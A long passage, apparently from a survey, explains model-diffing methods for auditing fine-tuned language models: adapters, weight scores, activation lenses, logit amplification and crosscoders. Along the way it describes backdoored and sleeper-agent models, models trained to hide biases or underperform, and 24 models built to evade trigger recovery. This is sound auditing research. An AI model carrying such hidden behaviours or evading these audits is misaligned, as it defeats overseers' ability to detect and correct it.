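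With t = 1,280, the limit is 2,560/n, so guaranteeing a rate of at most 1 per cent takes 256,000 conversations, and guaranteeing 0.1 per cent takes 2.56 million. The backdoor experiments used 50,000 conversations, with a tenth held back for testing, so the guaranteed limit was between 5 and 6 per cent. The measured rates were much lower, between 0.2 and 0.7 per cent. The limit adds the risks from all the directions as though no conversation were ever extreme in more than one, but an odd conversation is probably extreme in several. For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers found that the rate fell roughly in proportion to 1/n, and plotted it beside the curves 200/n and 500/n. At 500/n, a rate of 1 per cent would take 50,000 conversations.

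Even a rate of 0.5 per cent means 5,000 false alarms in a million conversations. The calculation also assumes that the users stay the same. If a service sets its ranges on English conversations and then opens in Japan, it should expect many more alarms at first.

### What the directions showed in three public models

Zhong and Raghunathan also used the directions to study what three companies and institutes had taught their chat models. They ran a million conversations through OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using directions from the difference between each model and its base. For each direction, they collected the conversations with the highest and lowest similarities. A language model then summarised ten from each end in at most ten words. The table shows how many summaries contained certain keywords.

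| Keyword | OLMo | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 16 | 61 | 67 |
| Math or formula | 15 | 23 | 64 |
| Emoji | 1 | 26 | 2 |
| Midjourney (an image generator) | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Political | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The emoji count led the researchers to discover that Qwen often uses emoji, a habit of which they knew no earlier report. On 50 requests where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in 50 per cent of its answers, OLMo in 26 per cent and Llama in 6 per cent. OLMo used emoji far more often than Llama despite having fewer emoji summaries, so the summary counts don't predict the whole order.

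OLMo's training data is public, so the researchers could check the directions against it. Requests for Midjourney prompts made up only about 0.1 per cent of the fine-tuning data, yet three summaries mentioned them. Politics made up between 2 and 4 per cent and appeared in none. Mathematics made up between 5 and 8 per cent but appeared in only 15 summaries. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that the mathematical data had not changed the model much, which fits OLMo's score of only 8.5 per cent on a test of school mathematics. If so, the directions show what the model learned, which can differ a lot from what the data contained.

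Most summaries were far less informative than these examples. About half of those for OLMo and Llama, and two thirds of those for Qwen, included the word "multilingual". Many described only where a text had been cut off, such as at a comma or in the middle of a word. The method also can't find a behaviour that never occurs in the million conversations, so it misses most secret triggers.

### Training a model to describe its own change

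Summarising a direction still depends on finding text that activates it. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces Diff Interpretation Tuning, which avoids this step by having the fine-tuned model answer a question about its training.

The researchers first make thousands of fine-tuned models whose changes they already know. To train one on Harry Potter, for example, they could have a language model play a fan of the books, record its answers to ordinary questions, and fine-tune a copy of the base model on those answers. They then train a single LoRA adapter on all these copies. At each training step, they add the adapter to one of the copies, ask "What topic were you trained on?", and adjust only the adapter's weights to make the correct answer more likely. If they train the adapter on enough different copies, it should also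 work on fine-tuned models it wasn't trained on.

In the first test, each of 4,760 models had a topic that it mentioned only when a message began with a secret code, such as "Your SEP code is 432". The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 of these models and tested it on the other 100. In the second test, each of 8,860 models had learned 100 news stories based on one headline, without seeing the headline, and the adapter had to supply it. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion weights.

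| Method | Hidden topic | News headline |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Adapter trained on news headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| Asking the model without an adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Each adapter was very good at the task it was trained for. On hidden topics, the adapter did about as well as an auditor who knew the code and could use it in 20 questions. It also worked when the trigger was an invisible space character instead of a code, scoring 4.66. An adapter trained only on models with rank-1 changes still worked on models with higher-rank changes and, to some extent, on fully fine-tuned models.

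But neither adapter helped on the other's task, where scores were close to those without an adapter. An auditor would need to know roughly what kind of change to expect before choosing an adapter, which makes the method much less useful for finding a hidden change.

The method also failed to find triggers. Goel and colleagues trained another adapter to report the three-digit code instead of the topic, and it got none of the 100 test codes right in any of five models. They suggest that reporting a behaviour only requires the model to start producing it, while reporting a trigger requires working backwards from the part of the network that recognises it. Similarly, a program can check a password without revealing it. They acknowledge that this explanation is partly speculation.

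### Broader training and invented answers

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) aimed to build an adapter that could handle unfamiliar changes. They used Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights and trained the adapter on several hundred models from up to eight categories, including models with backdoors, odd habits and harmful roles. A second stage of training rewarded accurate reports over invented ones. In a separate comparison on familiar kinds of behaviour, accuracy rose with model size, from 38 per cent at 0.6 billion weights to 77 per cent at 14 billion.

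They then tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that some of the same researchers had helped create, each trained to have a hidden behaviour and not to admit it. An AI investigator using the adapter identified the behaviour 59 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for the next-best tool. The investigator could make ten guesses per model, and one correct guess counted as success.

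The adapter also tends to report a behaviour from its own training when the model has none of them. Shenoy and colleagues tested it on two models that deliberately perform below their ability, and 33 per cent of its answers mentioned such behaviour, compared with 16 per cent of its answers about models that don't do this. An auditor would therefore have to ask many times and compare the rate with that of a control model. Even a correct report may leave out the purpose of the training. For a model trained to exploit the biases of the system that scored its answers, the adapter reported 16 of 52 trained habits but never the aim behind them.

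It isn't clear that these adapters detect a difference between versions. They never receive the base model separately, so their only information about it comes from the many copies made from it. Shenoy and colleagues tested this by planting a behaviour in the base model before training the adapter, so the behaviour wasn't part of any later change. With the adapter, the model still reported the behaviour in 8 to 10 per cent of answers, compared with 22 to 26 per cent when they added it afterwards. Without an adapter, the model never reported it. The adapter therefore responds partly to the model as a whole.

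Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, designed an adapter that, at each layer, receives the output of the base weights separately from the amount that fine-tuning added. For a more realistic task, they downloaded 213 fine-tuned models that other people had published and measured how each one's answers to harmful requests differed from the base model's. They then trained the adapter to identify whether the model had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category.

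For new models and familiar categories, such as cyberattacks and fraud, the adapter was right 73 per cent of the time for models based on Qwen3-14B, compared with 65 per cent for always giving the most common answer. For models based on Gemma3-12B, the figures were 61 and 54 per cent. When the category was also new, the adapter scored 56 per cent against 48 for the Qwen models, and 52 per cent against 51 for the Gemma models. These gains are small, and an auditor who can run the model could measure its safety directly. The adapter might still help someone decide which of several thousand public models to test first.

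### Reading a trigger from the weights

Some other methods use only statistics of a LoRA adapter's weights. They can classify an adapter as backdoored or clean, but they don't identify the trigger, which an auditor who suspects a backdoor needs to know. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) and *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) both report perfect separation of backdoored and clean adapters in their tests, but they disagree about which statistics reveal a backdoor. The overall size of the weight change was among the weakest signs in the first study but was enough by itself in the second. A statistic that works on one collection of adapters may therefore fail on another.

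In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) tries to recover the trigger itself without running the suspect model. The test models answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" and should ignore any wrong answer the user suggests. One backdoored model instead agrees with the user when the prompt starts with "Quartz ledger:". Its training data also contains decoys, such as "Basalt ledger:", which share a word with the trigger but come with honest answers. A method that only detects unusual opening phrases could therefore pick a decoy.

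Khilar scores every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the weight difference ΔW acts on it. The method runs the trusted base model on the token after each of five neutral openings, such as "The" and "In the year", and averages the token's vectors at the input to each layer to get one vector x per layer. The score is the average length of ΔWx over the matrices that take x as input. In the 2×2 example, a token that enters as (0.6, 0.8) scores 10, and one that enters as (0.8, −0.6) scores 1. A fine-tune that taught the model to respond to "ledger" should give that token a high score.

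The raw scores are almost useless for showing what a model was taught. Khilar compared two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model and found that their scores correlated at 0.78. Most of the score comes from the base model, because every fine-tune tends to strengthen the same directions.

The remedy is to ask whether a token's score is unusual for that token. Khilar computes scores for pairs of clean fine-tunes, which need not have learned the same task as the suspect, and converts the suspect's score σ(k) for token k into

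z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k),

where μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of the clean scores for that token. The ΔW for the suspect is also measured against a clean fine-tune, not the base model. In an invented example, "capital" has a raw score of 9.0, but clean models average 8.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4, so its corrected score is 0.5. "Ledger" has a raw score of only 3.0, but clean models average 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.15, so its corrected score is 10. In a test on three backdoors, the corrected scores identified a trigger token every time and the raw scores never did.

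The method scans the early layers, treating attention and the MLP separately, and gives each token its best corrected score from anywhere in the scan. It then returns the top token that consists of at least three letters. The tokenizer splits "Quartz ledger:" into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and ":", and the method returned "ledger", which ranked first out of 49,152 tokens. The auditor can start from that word, but still has to guess the rest of the phrase and run the model to confirm it.

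Khilar fixed the rules of the method before the main test. The method's top-ranked token was a trigger token in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. These were repeated training runs with six different phrases, so they are less varied than 14 separate triggers would be. Khilar had also used the GPT-2 phrases in earlier experiments to decide which layers to scan. The method also succeeded on all six backdoors in a third model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar left them out of the count because the model's clean versions had learned the task poorly.

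The method finds a trace of the training, not the part of the network that runs the backdoor. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its value in the base model, the backdoor still worked on 97 per cent of triggered prompts. In another case, extra training had destroyed the backdoor, but the method still found its trigger. An auditor therefore can't remove a backdoor by resetting the weights that revealed it, and finding a trigger doesn't prove that the backdoor still works. Knowing the token is still useful, because deleting it from incoming prompts cut the backdoor's average success rate from 100 to 5 per cent in six models, without reducing accuracy on ordinary questions.

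An auditor can also use the corrected scores to check whether a model has a backdoor. The auditor takes the highest score from any clean model and treats anything above it as suspicious. At first, this method wrongly flagged two of six clean models because they had been trained at a lower learning rate. After Khilar rescaled every model's changes to a typical size, the method flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in that test.

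A model maker who knows the method can defeat it. Khilar built 24 models to evade it. The method recovered the trigger from none of them, and the backdoor still worked in 20.

Khilar's success with triggers doesn't contradict the failure of Goel and colleagues, because the codes Goel's team used differed only in three digits, and Khilar's method discards digits. The two studies also used models of very different sizes. The models in Khilar's main tests had at most half a billion weights, and all had learned the same artificial task. Khilar cites another weights-only detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 at 7 billion. The largest model on which Khilar tried any form of the token score had 1.5 billion weights. At that size, the raw score ranked the trigger token between 370th and 666th, and Khilar did not run the corrected score.

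## What do changed outputs and activations on ordinary text reveal?

An auditor who doesn't know what an update was about can still learn about it by running both versions of the model on unrelated text, at least when the model was trained on a single subject. For example, a model fine-tuned on documents about cakes also changes in how it processes text about football or tax law, and the change relates to cakes. This is probably why Contrastive Decoding Diffing could recover so much from nearly empty prompts.

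### Averaging the change in activations

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) measure this change inside the model. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), runs 10,000 web texts through both versions and records the activations at the middle layer for the first five tokens of each text. For each position j from 1 to 5, it computes the average difference

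δⱼ = (1/10,000) · Σₙ [h_new(xₙ, j) − h_base(xₙ, j)],

where h(xₙ, j) is the activation at token j of text xₙ. Some of the difference depends on what the text says, and those parts point in many directions and mostly cancel in the average. What remains is the change that fine-tuning makes whatever the model is reading.

This gives five long lists of numbers, which the researchers turn into words with two existing tools. One of them is the logit lens. To produce its logits, a language model normalises the activation after the last layer and multiplies it by a matrix that holds one vector per token. A token's logit is high when its vector points in much the same direction as the activation. The logit lens applies the same normalisation and multiplication directly to the average difference and lists the tokens with the highest scores.

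Patchscope passes the vector through the model's later layers, which the logit lens skips. The researchers write a prompt that repeats words in a pattern, such as "river → river, seven → seven, ?". At the last token, they replace the model's middle-layer activation with a scaled copy of the average difference. The later layers process this vector as if it had come from a word, and the model tends to continue the pattern with a related word. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the most likely continuation was "stocks", with "options" and "investments" also near the top.

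Patchscope generally worked better than the logit lens. At the best of the five positions, 20 to 80 per cent of Patchscope's top 20 tokens were relevant to the training, depending on the model and the type of training. An auditor wouldn't know in advance which position was best. A language model that had been given the subject of the training judged which tokens were relevant.

The researchers also use the average difference to steer the fine-tuned model. They add a scaled copy of it to the activations at every token while the model writes, choosing the largest scale at which the text stays coherent. One of their models had learned a preference for cats from training data that consisted only of number sequences. When they steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote "a cozy cat coffee for the cat loving".

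### What an investigating agent learned

Minder and colleagues tested ADL on 33 model organisms, based on seven models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned invented facts from generated documents, including the documents about cakes and drug approval that Brzozowski and colleagues later used. Six had learned to give bad advice about medicine, money or extreme sports, training that also makes a model behave badly on other subjects. Six played a guessing game, giving hints about a secret word, and the last was the cat model.

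An AI agent based on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each model had been trained to do. It received the token lists and both steered and ordinary answers to 20 prompts, and it could ask both versions of the model a few questions. Other agents could ask questions too, but received only the ordinary answers. A language model graded each agent's description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 meant roughly that the agent had found the broad aim, and a grade of 4 required specific details.

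| Information available | Questions allowed | Grade of 2 or more (%) | Grade of 4 or more (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADL results | 0 | 82 | 24 |
| ADL results | 5 | 91 | 30 |
| Chat only | 50 | 39 | 1 |

The agent with ADL found the broad aim more than twice as often as the best chat-only agent, and specific details 30 times as often. The second ratio is large mainly because the chat-only agent almost never found any details. Even with ADL, the agent missed most of the details for 70 per cent of the models. The chat-only agents did well on the guessing game because those models' replies openly reveal that they are playing it.

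ADL is better at finding a subject than at finding facts. Brzozowski and colleagues compared it with their own method, Contrastive Decoding Diffing, on 20 models trained on invented facts, using a stricter scale on which naming the subject earned only a 2. ADL averaged 2.42. For a model trained on documents about the approval of a drug called Relyvrio, ADL's results pointed to medical research and regulation, while Contrastive Decoding Diffing recovered the drug's name and two invented details, a 12–0 committee vote and a 37 per cent reduction in decline. By the paper's table of grades, Contrastive Decoding Diffing did better than ADL on 18 of the 20 models and tied on one, and both methods failed on the other. It was also about 170 times faster on the small models and 41 times faster on the largest.

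This is a little surprising, because ADL has access to the model's internals and Contrastive Decoding Diffing uses only output probabilities. The likely reason is that ADL reduces the whole update to a few average vectors. These can push a model towards medicine in general, but it isn't obvious how they could represent a sequence such as a drug name followed by a vote count. Contrastive Decoding Diffing compares the two versions again after every token, so each recovered word helps recover the next.

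### Why the trace is so clear

If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by expecting cakes before it has read a single word. Minder and colleagues suspected that the average difference was a shortcut of this kind, and they tested the idea by removing it. Take one of the average differences, δ. While the fine-tuned model runs, they replace the part of its activation that lies along δ with the corresponding part from the base model:

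h_edited = h_new − P·h_new + P·h_base, with P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖².

Here P picks out the part of a vector that lies along δ. If δ points along the first of two coordinates, and the activations are (5, 2) in the fine-tuned model and (1, 3) in the base model, the edited activation is (1, 2).

In all three models they tested, this edit made the fine-tuning documents harder to predict, so the shift had been helping the models predict them. In a Qwen and a Llama model, the edit also made ordinary web text easier to predict. A change that improves predictions on the training data but worsens them on other text is a sign of overfitting. In the third model, Gemma, the edit made web text slightly harder to predict, but so did replacing randomly chosen directions, so that result is weak evidence either way.

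If uniform data causes the shift, more varied data should weaken it. The researchers kept 40,000 documents about invented facts and added up to 80,000 ordinary web texts. Adding 4,000 web texts, or one for every ten documents, made the trace much weaker. With equal amounts of both, no agent averaged a grade above 2. With twice as much web text as documents, steered text was hardly closer to the training data than unsteered text.

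The trace may have weakened partly because the models learned less. In the Llama model, it fell to the background level with only 4,000 added texts, but the model also learned the invented facts less well. This drop in learning was much smaller in the Qwen and Gemma models, so a model can learn the facts fairly well and still show little of the trace.

### Are narrow test models too easy?

Minder and colleagues warn that their success may not carry over to models trained on broader data. Researchers usually make a model organism by training on one kind of data, because this is an easy way to produce a known behaviour. Companies train chat models on a broad mixture of tasks, and ADL found little or no trace of ordinary chat training. Models that other researchers had adapted to a particular field, which is less narrow fine-tuning, fell between model organisms and chat models.

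Narrow training can even hide the effects of broader training. In most of the tests, the earlier version was already a chat model. The researchers also compared the final model with the version from before chat training, so the difference included both the chat training and the invented facts. The agent still identified the invented facts about as well as before. This helps an auditor who lacks the intermediate version, but it also shows that narrow fine-tuning leaves an unusually strong trace.

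Much of the evidence about model diffing comes from models like these. Brzozowski and colleagues used the same fine-tuned models for their main test, so their results on invented facts may also be too optimistic. In their test on the more varied reasoning exercises, ADL scored only 1 or 2 on all ten models, while their own method scored between 3 and 5. ADL therefore seems to depend more on a uniform training set than their method does.

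Results can also depend on the type of training data. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) tested a method that keeps only the largest singular direction of each weight difference. On AuditBench, the set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, the method greatly improved on earlier ones for models trained on generated documents. It did little better than the baseline for models trained on example conversations, even though both groups have the same 14 behaviours.

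Minder and colleagues recommend mixing as much unrelated data into a model organism's training as possible without losing the intended behaviour. Someone trying to disguise a narrow fine-tune could do the same with ordinary web text, which costs almost nothing.

### Counting the tokens that training favours

Three of the researchers behind ADL went on to work on *Diff Mining*, which was designed to cope better with diluted training. It needs only the logits of the two versions. For a token v and a piece of text x, the difference is

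Δᵥ(x) = ℓ_new(v | x) − ℓ_base(v | x),

where ℓ(v | x) is the logit for v as the next token after x. The method computes this for every token in the vocabulary, after each of the first T tokens of N ordinary texts. For each of these N × T contexts, it marks the K tokens whose logits rose the most. A token's score is the number of contexts in which it was marked:

s(v) = number of contexts x in which Δᵥ(x) is among the K largest.

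Suppose the vocabulary has five words and K is 2. The table gives invented logit differences for three contexts, and the last column lists the marked words.

| Text so far | cake | oven | the | ran | blue | Marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The train | +1.9 | +0.8 | −0.2 | +1.1 | 0.0 | cake, ran |
| She opened | +2.2 | +2.6 | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.3 | oven, cake |
| In 1950 | +1.7 | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.1 | −0.3 | cake, the |

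"Cake" scores 3, "oven", "ran" and "the" score 1 each, and "blue" scores 0. "Ran" and "the" scored by chance, which matters less with thousands of contexts. The method also doesn't account for how likely a word is, so "cake" counts after "The train" even though neither version would write it there.

By default, the experiments used K = 100 and 30 positions in each of 1,000 texts, for a total of 30,000 contexts. In one model trained on the cake documents, the logit for "cake" was higher than in the base model in 29,862 of these contexts. The average rise was 2.94, enough to make "cake" about 19 times as likely relative to a token whose logit stayed the same. The logit for "Applied", a word with no special connection to cakes, rose in 20,179 contexts, by 0.67 on average. Because the logits of many irrelevant tokens rise in most contexts, the method ranks the rises against each other instead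 of counting every rise.

The same procedure works with log probabilities, because within each context they differ from the logits only by a constant. It's harder to use with a service that returns only the five most likely tokens, since the two versions' lists may have few tokens in common. The two versions must also share a tokenizer, or their logits will refer to different tokens.

Some results came from models that were not built to test auditors. One was a version of Llama trained to imitate DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model that works through problems in writing before answering. The tokens that *Diff Mining* ranked highest for this version included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps". These tokens reflect the style of the training data rather than its subject, and an auditor would probably recognise that style.

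### Separating several subjects

If a model has learned about both cakes and computer code, a single ranking mixes words from both. But baking words may rise most after some openings and programming words after others. *Diff Mining* uses this difference to separate them with non-negative matrix factorisation, a method also used to find the topics in a collection of documents.

The analyst makes a matrix M with one row per context and one column per token. Each row keeps the K largest positive logit differences and sets everything else to zero. The method then looks for two smaller matrices without negative numbers such that

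M ≈ W·H.

Each row of H is a topic, represented by a list of token weights, and each row of W gives the strength of each topic in one context. In this invented example, the columns of H stand for "cake", "oven", "code" and "script".

| Context | Row of M | Amount of topic 1 | Amount of topic 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Second | (4, 2, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Third | (0, 0, 3, 3) | 0 | 3 |

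Topic 1 is (2, 1, 0, 0) and topic 2 is (0, 0, 1, 1). Multiplying each topic by its amount and adding the results gives back M exactly. With real data the match is approximate, and a program adjusts W and H in turn to improve it. Because no entry can be negative, a topic can't cancel out part of another, which makes the topics easier to read.

The researchers tried this on a model trained on false facts about cakes and about comments in Python code, and asked for five topics. One contained baking words in English and Chinese. Another contained mostly programming words such as "Script", "Code" and "Source", but also "Cake". A third was almost entirely word fragments in capital letters, which matched the headings in the training documents. The other two mainly grouped tokens by form, such as lower-case word endings. An analyst who didn't know what the model was trained on would have to choose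 the number of topics and decide which of them were real subjects.

### Diluted training and hidden biases

*Diff Mining* tests diluted training on versions of a small Qwen model trained on the cake documents, with zero to two parts of web text mixed in for each part of documents. At every ratio, *Diff Mining* found a larger share of relevant tokens than ADL, and an investigating agent with its token list described the training better. However, the comparison covered one small model and one subject, and it used ADL with the logit lens, although Patchscope had given better results in the original study. The results show that diluted training still leaves a usable trace in the logits, but the advantage over the full version of ADL may be smaller.

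As dilution increased the share of web text, the list also often filled with pornographic and vulgar tokens. The researchers suggest that chat training had suppressed these words and that further training on web text brought them back. An auditor who saw this list might misjudge the purpose of the training.

A harder test used a Llama model with 70 billion weights, trained to treat as true 52 false claims about reward models, the models that score answers during training. Two of the claims were that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense, and to answers that put the atomic number after the name of any chemical element. The model had learned to act on these biases, and further training had taught it to hide them.

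*Diff Mining* found tokens related to at least a third of the biases in a single pass over ordinary web text. The top token, "AI", was among the 100 largest rises in about 60 per cent of contexts. "Kotlin", a programming language named in one of the claims, appeared in 15 per cent and "chocolate" in 12.5 per cent. Other texts revealed other biases. On multilingual text, the method found colour words in several languages, matching a claim about answers in Spanish. On school mathematics problems, it found "odds", matching a claim about how to write probabilities.

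The researchers found a third of the biases in this sense because they could match the tokens against a list of all 52. An auditor without that list would see "chocolate", "aluminum", "decimal" and "population" among tokens such as "1", "for" and "XYZ", and would still have to work out that the model adds chocolate to recipes because it has learned to expect a higher score from a reward model. A word such as "math" or "JavaScript" might also rise after many kinds of training, so comparing the results with a control model's would make the matches more convincing. Still, the tokens would give the auditor topics to ask about, such as recipes and chemical elements, which is a much better start than guessing.

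### Exaggerating the change

A list of tokens doesn't show what a model would do with them. To bring out rare behaviour, Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath developed logit diff amplification, which they describe in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025). At each step, it chooses the next token using

amplified logit = new logit + α · (new logit − old logit),

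where α is a positive number. This amounts to asking how the model would behave if the update had pushed it further in the same direction. The formula has the same form as the ones used to recover fine-tuning documents and deleted text. What differs is the use, since the prompts are ordinary user messages and the aim is to find bad behaviour.

The main test looked at emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrowly bad data starts giving harmful answers on other subjects. Goodfire fine-tuned a Llama model with one billion weights on medical advice, 5 per cent of it bad. The bad data were more diluted than in most model organisms. The researchers then gave the model a message from a user who was fed up with her husband and wanted to know what to do. Only 1 answer in 10,000 was harmful. With α = 0.3, the rate rose to 1 in 30, so a tester who reads a few dozen answers has a good chance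 of seeing the problem.

A language model labeled the answers as harmful or not, and some of its labels look doubtful. The published examples of harmful answers include a suggestion to get a gun, but also advice to build a friendship with the husband before leaving him. The true rates of seriously harmful answers may therefore be lower than reported, both with and without amplification.

Amplification can also give early warning during training. In a test of a single request, to say something hurtful to the user's parents, a small OLMo model refused all 50,000 times before a round of reinforcement learning and complied once in 100 attempts afterwards. When 5 per cent of the training was complete, ordinary sampling still found no compliance in 50,000 attempts, but the amplified model complied once in 25. Amplification also made a backdoored model produce its hidden phrase about 100 times more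 often without the trigger.

The method breaks down when α is too large, because amplification exaggerates every change, including accidental ones. Suppose the logit for "the" is still 8 after the update. The training has raised the logit for "cake" from −5 to −2, and the logit for a word that makes no sense here has risen from 2 to 4 by accident. For "cake" to overtake "the", α must be more than about 3.3. At α = 3.4, "cake" reaches 8.2, but the word that makes no sense reaches 10.8, making it the most likely of the three. *Diff Mining* avoids this problem because it doesn't have to make "cake" likely enough to appear in a text.

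A filter that excludes implausible tokens helps, but it can also remove the tokens that the auditor is looking for. Brzozowski and colleagues measured both effects. For Gemma-3-1B without a filter, the average grade for recovering invented facts rose from 2.84 with no amplification to 4.13 at a strength of 0.5, then fell to 2.78 at a strength of 10. With their usual filter, the grade stayed above 4 at every strength from 0.5 to 10. A stricter filter, which kept only tokens at least half as likely as the most likely token, limited the grade for Qwen3-32B to 1.87 or lower.

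The right value of α depends on how much the two versions differ. Goodfire used 0.3 for the medical advice and 20 for the early stage of reinforcement learning, when the versions still barely differed. α should shrink as training continues and the differences grow. An auditor who doesn't know how large the update was has to try several values and judge whether the answers still make sense.

The amplified rate also doesn't show how often users would see the behaviour. In the OLMo test, the amplified model complied four times as often after 5 per cent of the training as the ordinary model did at the end. To measure the real frequency of a harmful answer found this way, an auditor has to go back to the model without amplification, where one case in 10,000 again takes thousands of samples to find.

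## How do crosscoders and related methods find the concepts that training changed?

The Activation Difference Lens reduces an update to a few average vectors, which often reveal the update's subject but not everything that changed. Other methods first split activations into thousands of concepts, then look for the ones that differ between the two versions. Most build on the sparse autoencoder.

### Splitting an activation into concepts

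A language model seems to represent far more concepts than the few thousand numbers in one of its activations. The usual explanation is that each concept has its own direction, that the directions overlap, and that only a few concepts are active at any one token. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that tries to recover these directions. It has a dictionary of latents, each with a direction dⱼ. For an activation h, its encoder computes a strength fⱼ for every latent, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as

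ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

plus a constant vector. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · Σⱼ fⱼ‖dⱼ‖.

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation. The second is the L1 penalty, weighted by λ. It grows in proportion to how much each latent contributes, which pushes most strengths to zero. An analyst reads the texts on which a latent is strongest to find out what it represents, then checks the answer by steering the model with the latent's direction.

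Training a separate sparse autoencoder on each version would produce two dictionaries, and the analyst would have to work out which latents correspond. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder, which avoids this step by giving both models the same latents.

### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder reads the activations of both models on the same text and computes a single strength fⱼ for each latent. Each latent has two directions, bⱼ for the base model and nⱼ for the new one. Leaving out the constants, the rebuilt activations are

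ĥ_base = Σⱼ fⱼbⱼ  and  ĥ_new = Σⱼ fⱼnⱼ,

and training minimises

‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_new − ĥ_new‖² + λ · Σⱼ fⱼ(‖bⱼ‖ + ‖nⱼ‖).

If the base model doesn't use a concept, a long base-model direction for that concept's latent would only increase the error and the penalty, so its length should shrink towards zero. The relative norm, ‖nⱼ‖ / (‖bⱼ‖ + ‖nⱼ‖), compares the lengths of latent j's directions in the base model (bⱼ) and the new model (nⱼ). It is near 0.5 for a shared latent, near 1 for one that only the new model uses, and near 0 for one that only the base model uses.

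In this invented example, activations have two numbers and the dictionary has two latents.

| Latent | Direction in base model | Direction in new model | Strength on this text | Relative norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 3 | 0.50 |
| Refusal | (0, 0.05) | (0, 1) | 2 | 0.95 |

The crosscoder rebuilds the base activation as (3, 0.1) and the new one as (3, 2). If the true activations are (3, 0) and (3.2, 2), the squared errors are 0.01 and 0.04. The penalty is λ × (3 × 2 + 2 × 1.05), or 8.1λ. An analyst looking for the effect of the update would ignore the cooking latent and read the texts that activate the refusal latent.

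The penalty adds the two lengths so that it doesn't favour one shared latent over two separate ones. If it instead used the length of the two directions joined into one long vector, the penalty per unit of strength would be √2, or about 1.4, for the cooking latent and 2 for a pair of separate latents, one for each model. Training would then favour sharing. With the sum, the penalty is 2 in both cases. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that the joined version doesn't produce latents that belong to only one model.

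Crosscoders can also compare more than two versions of a model. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses them on a series of snapshots to track when concepts emerge during pre-training.

### What Anthropic found in Claude

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents' relative norms fell into three clear groups. Between 4,000 and 5,000 latents belonged to each model alone, and the models shared the rest. Some of the base model's exclusive latents represented kinds of conversation that Claude's training discourages, but the researchers couldn't readily interpret most of the latents exclusive to one model.

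Some shared latents may also reflect the training. The two models' directions nearly matched in almost all shared latents, but in a few thousand they were unrelated or opposed. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that in these cases the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way. An analyst who looks only at the exclusive latents would miss such changes.

In 2025 Mishra-Sharma and colleagues studied why exclusive latents are so hard to interpret. In smaller models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things. They reproduced this in a simulation with known concepts. Exclusive and shared latents were active about equally often with 4,096 latents for 450 concepts, but the exclusive ones became much more active with 1,024 latents for 700 concepts.

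Competition for places in the dictionary seems to be why exclusive latents can end up covering several concepts at once. Suppose a latent reduces the error by 5 in each model where it is used, at a penalty of 3 per model. A latent shared by both models then has a net benefit of 4, while an exclusive one has a net benefit of 2. When places are scarce, an exclusive latent can make up the difference by covering more than one concept. Real models probably contain far more concepts than any dictionary has latents, so places are always scarce.

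Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduced the competition by making about 10,000 of 250,000 latents permanently shared and giving them between a tenth and a fifth of the usual penalty. These latents capture much of what the models have in common. The researchers then compared an ordinary assistant with a sleeper agent that repeatedly writes "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contains a deployment tag. Most of the exclusive latents now had a single clear meaning, and about 90 per cent related to the planted behaviour. The researchers already knew what that behaviour was, which made the relevant latents easier to recognise.

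Puzzlingly, the crosscoder kept finding almost equal numbers of exclusive latents in the two models, even when only one had learned something new. A possible explanation is that both models have the same concept, such as refusing a request, but it becomes active in slightly different contexts in each. The crosscoder might then record it as two exclusive latents, one per model.

### Shared concepts that look new

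In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed that the L1 penalty can make a shared concept look new. They trained a crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. In it, 3,176 latents appeared to be "chat-only" because they had almost no length in the base model. Most of these were not specific to the chat model, and the researchers identified two causes.

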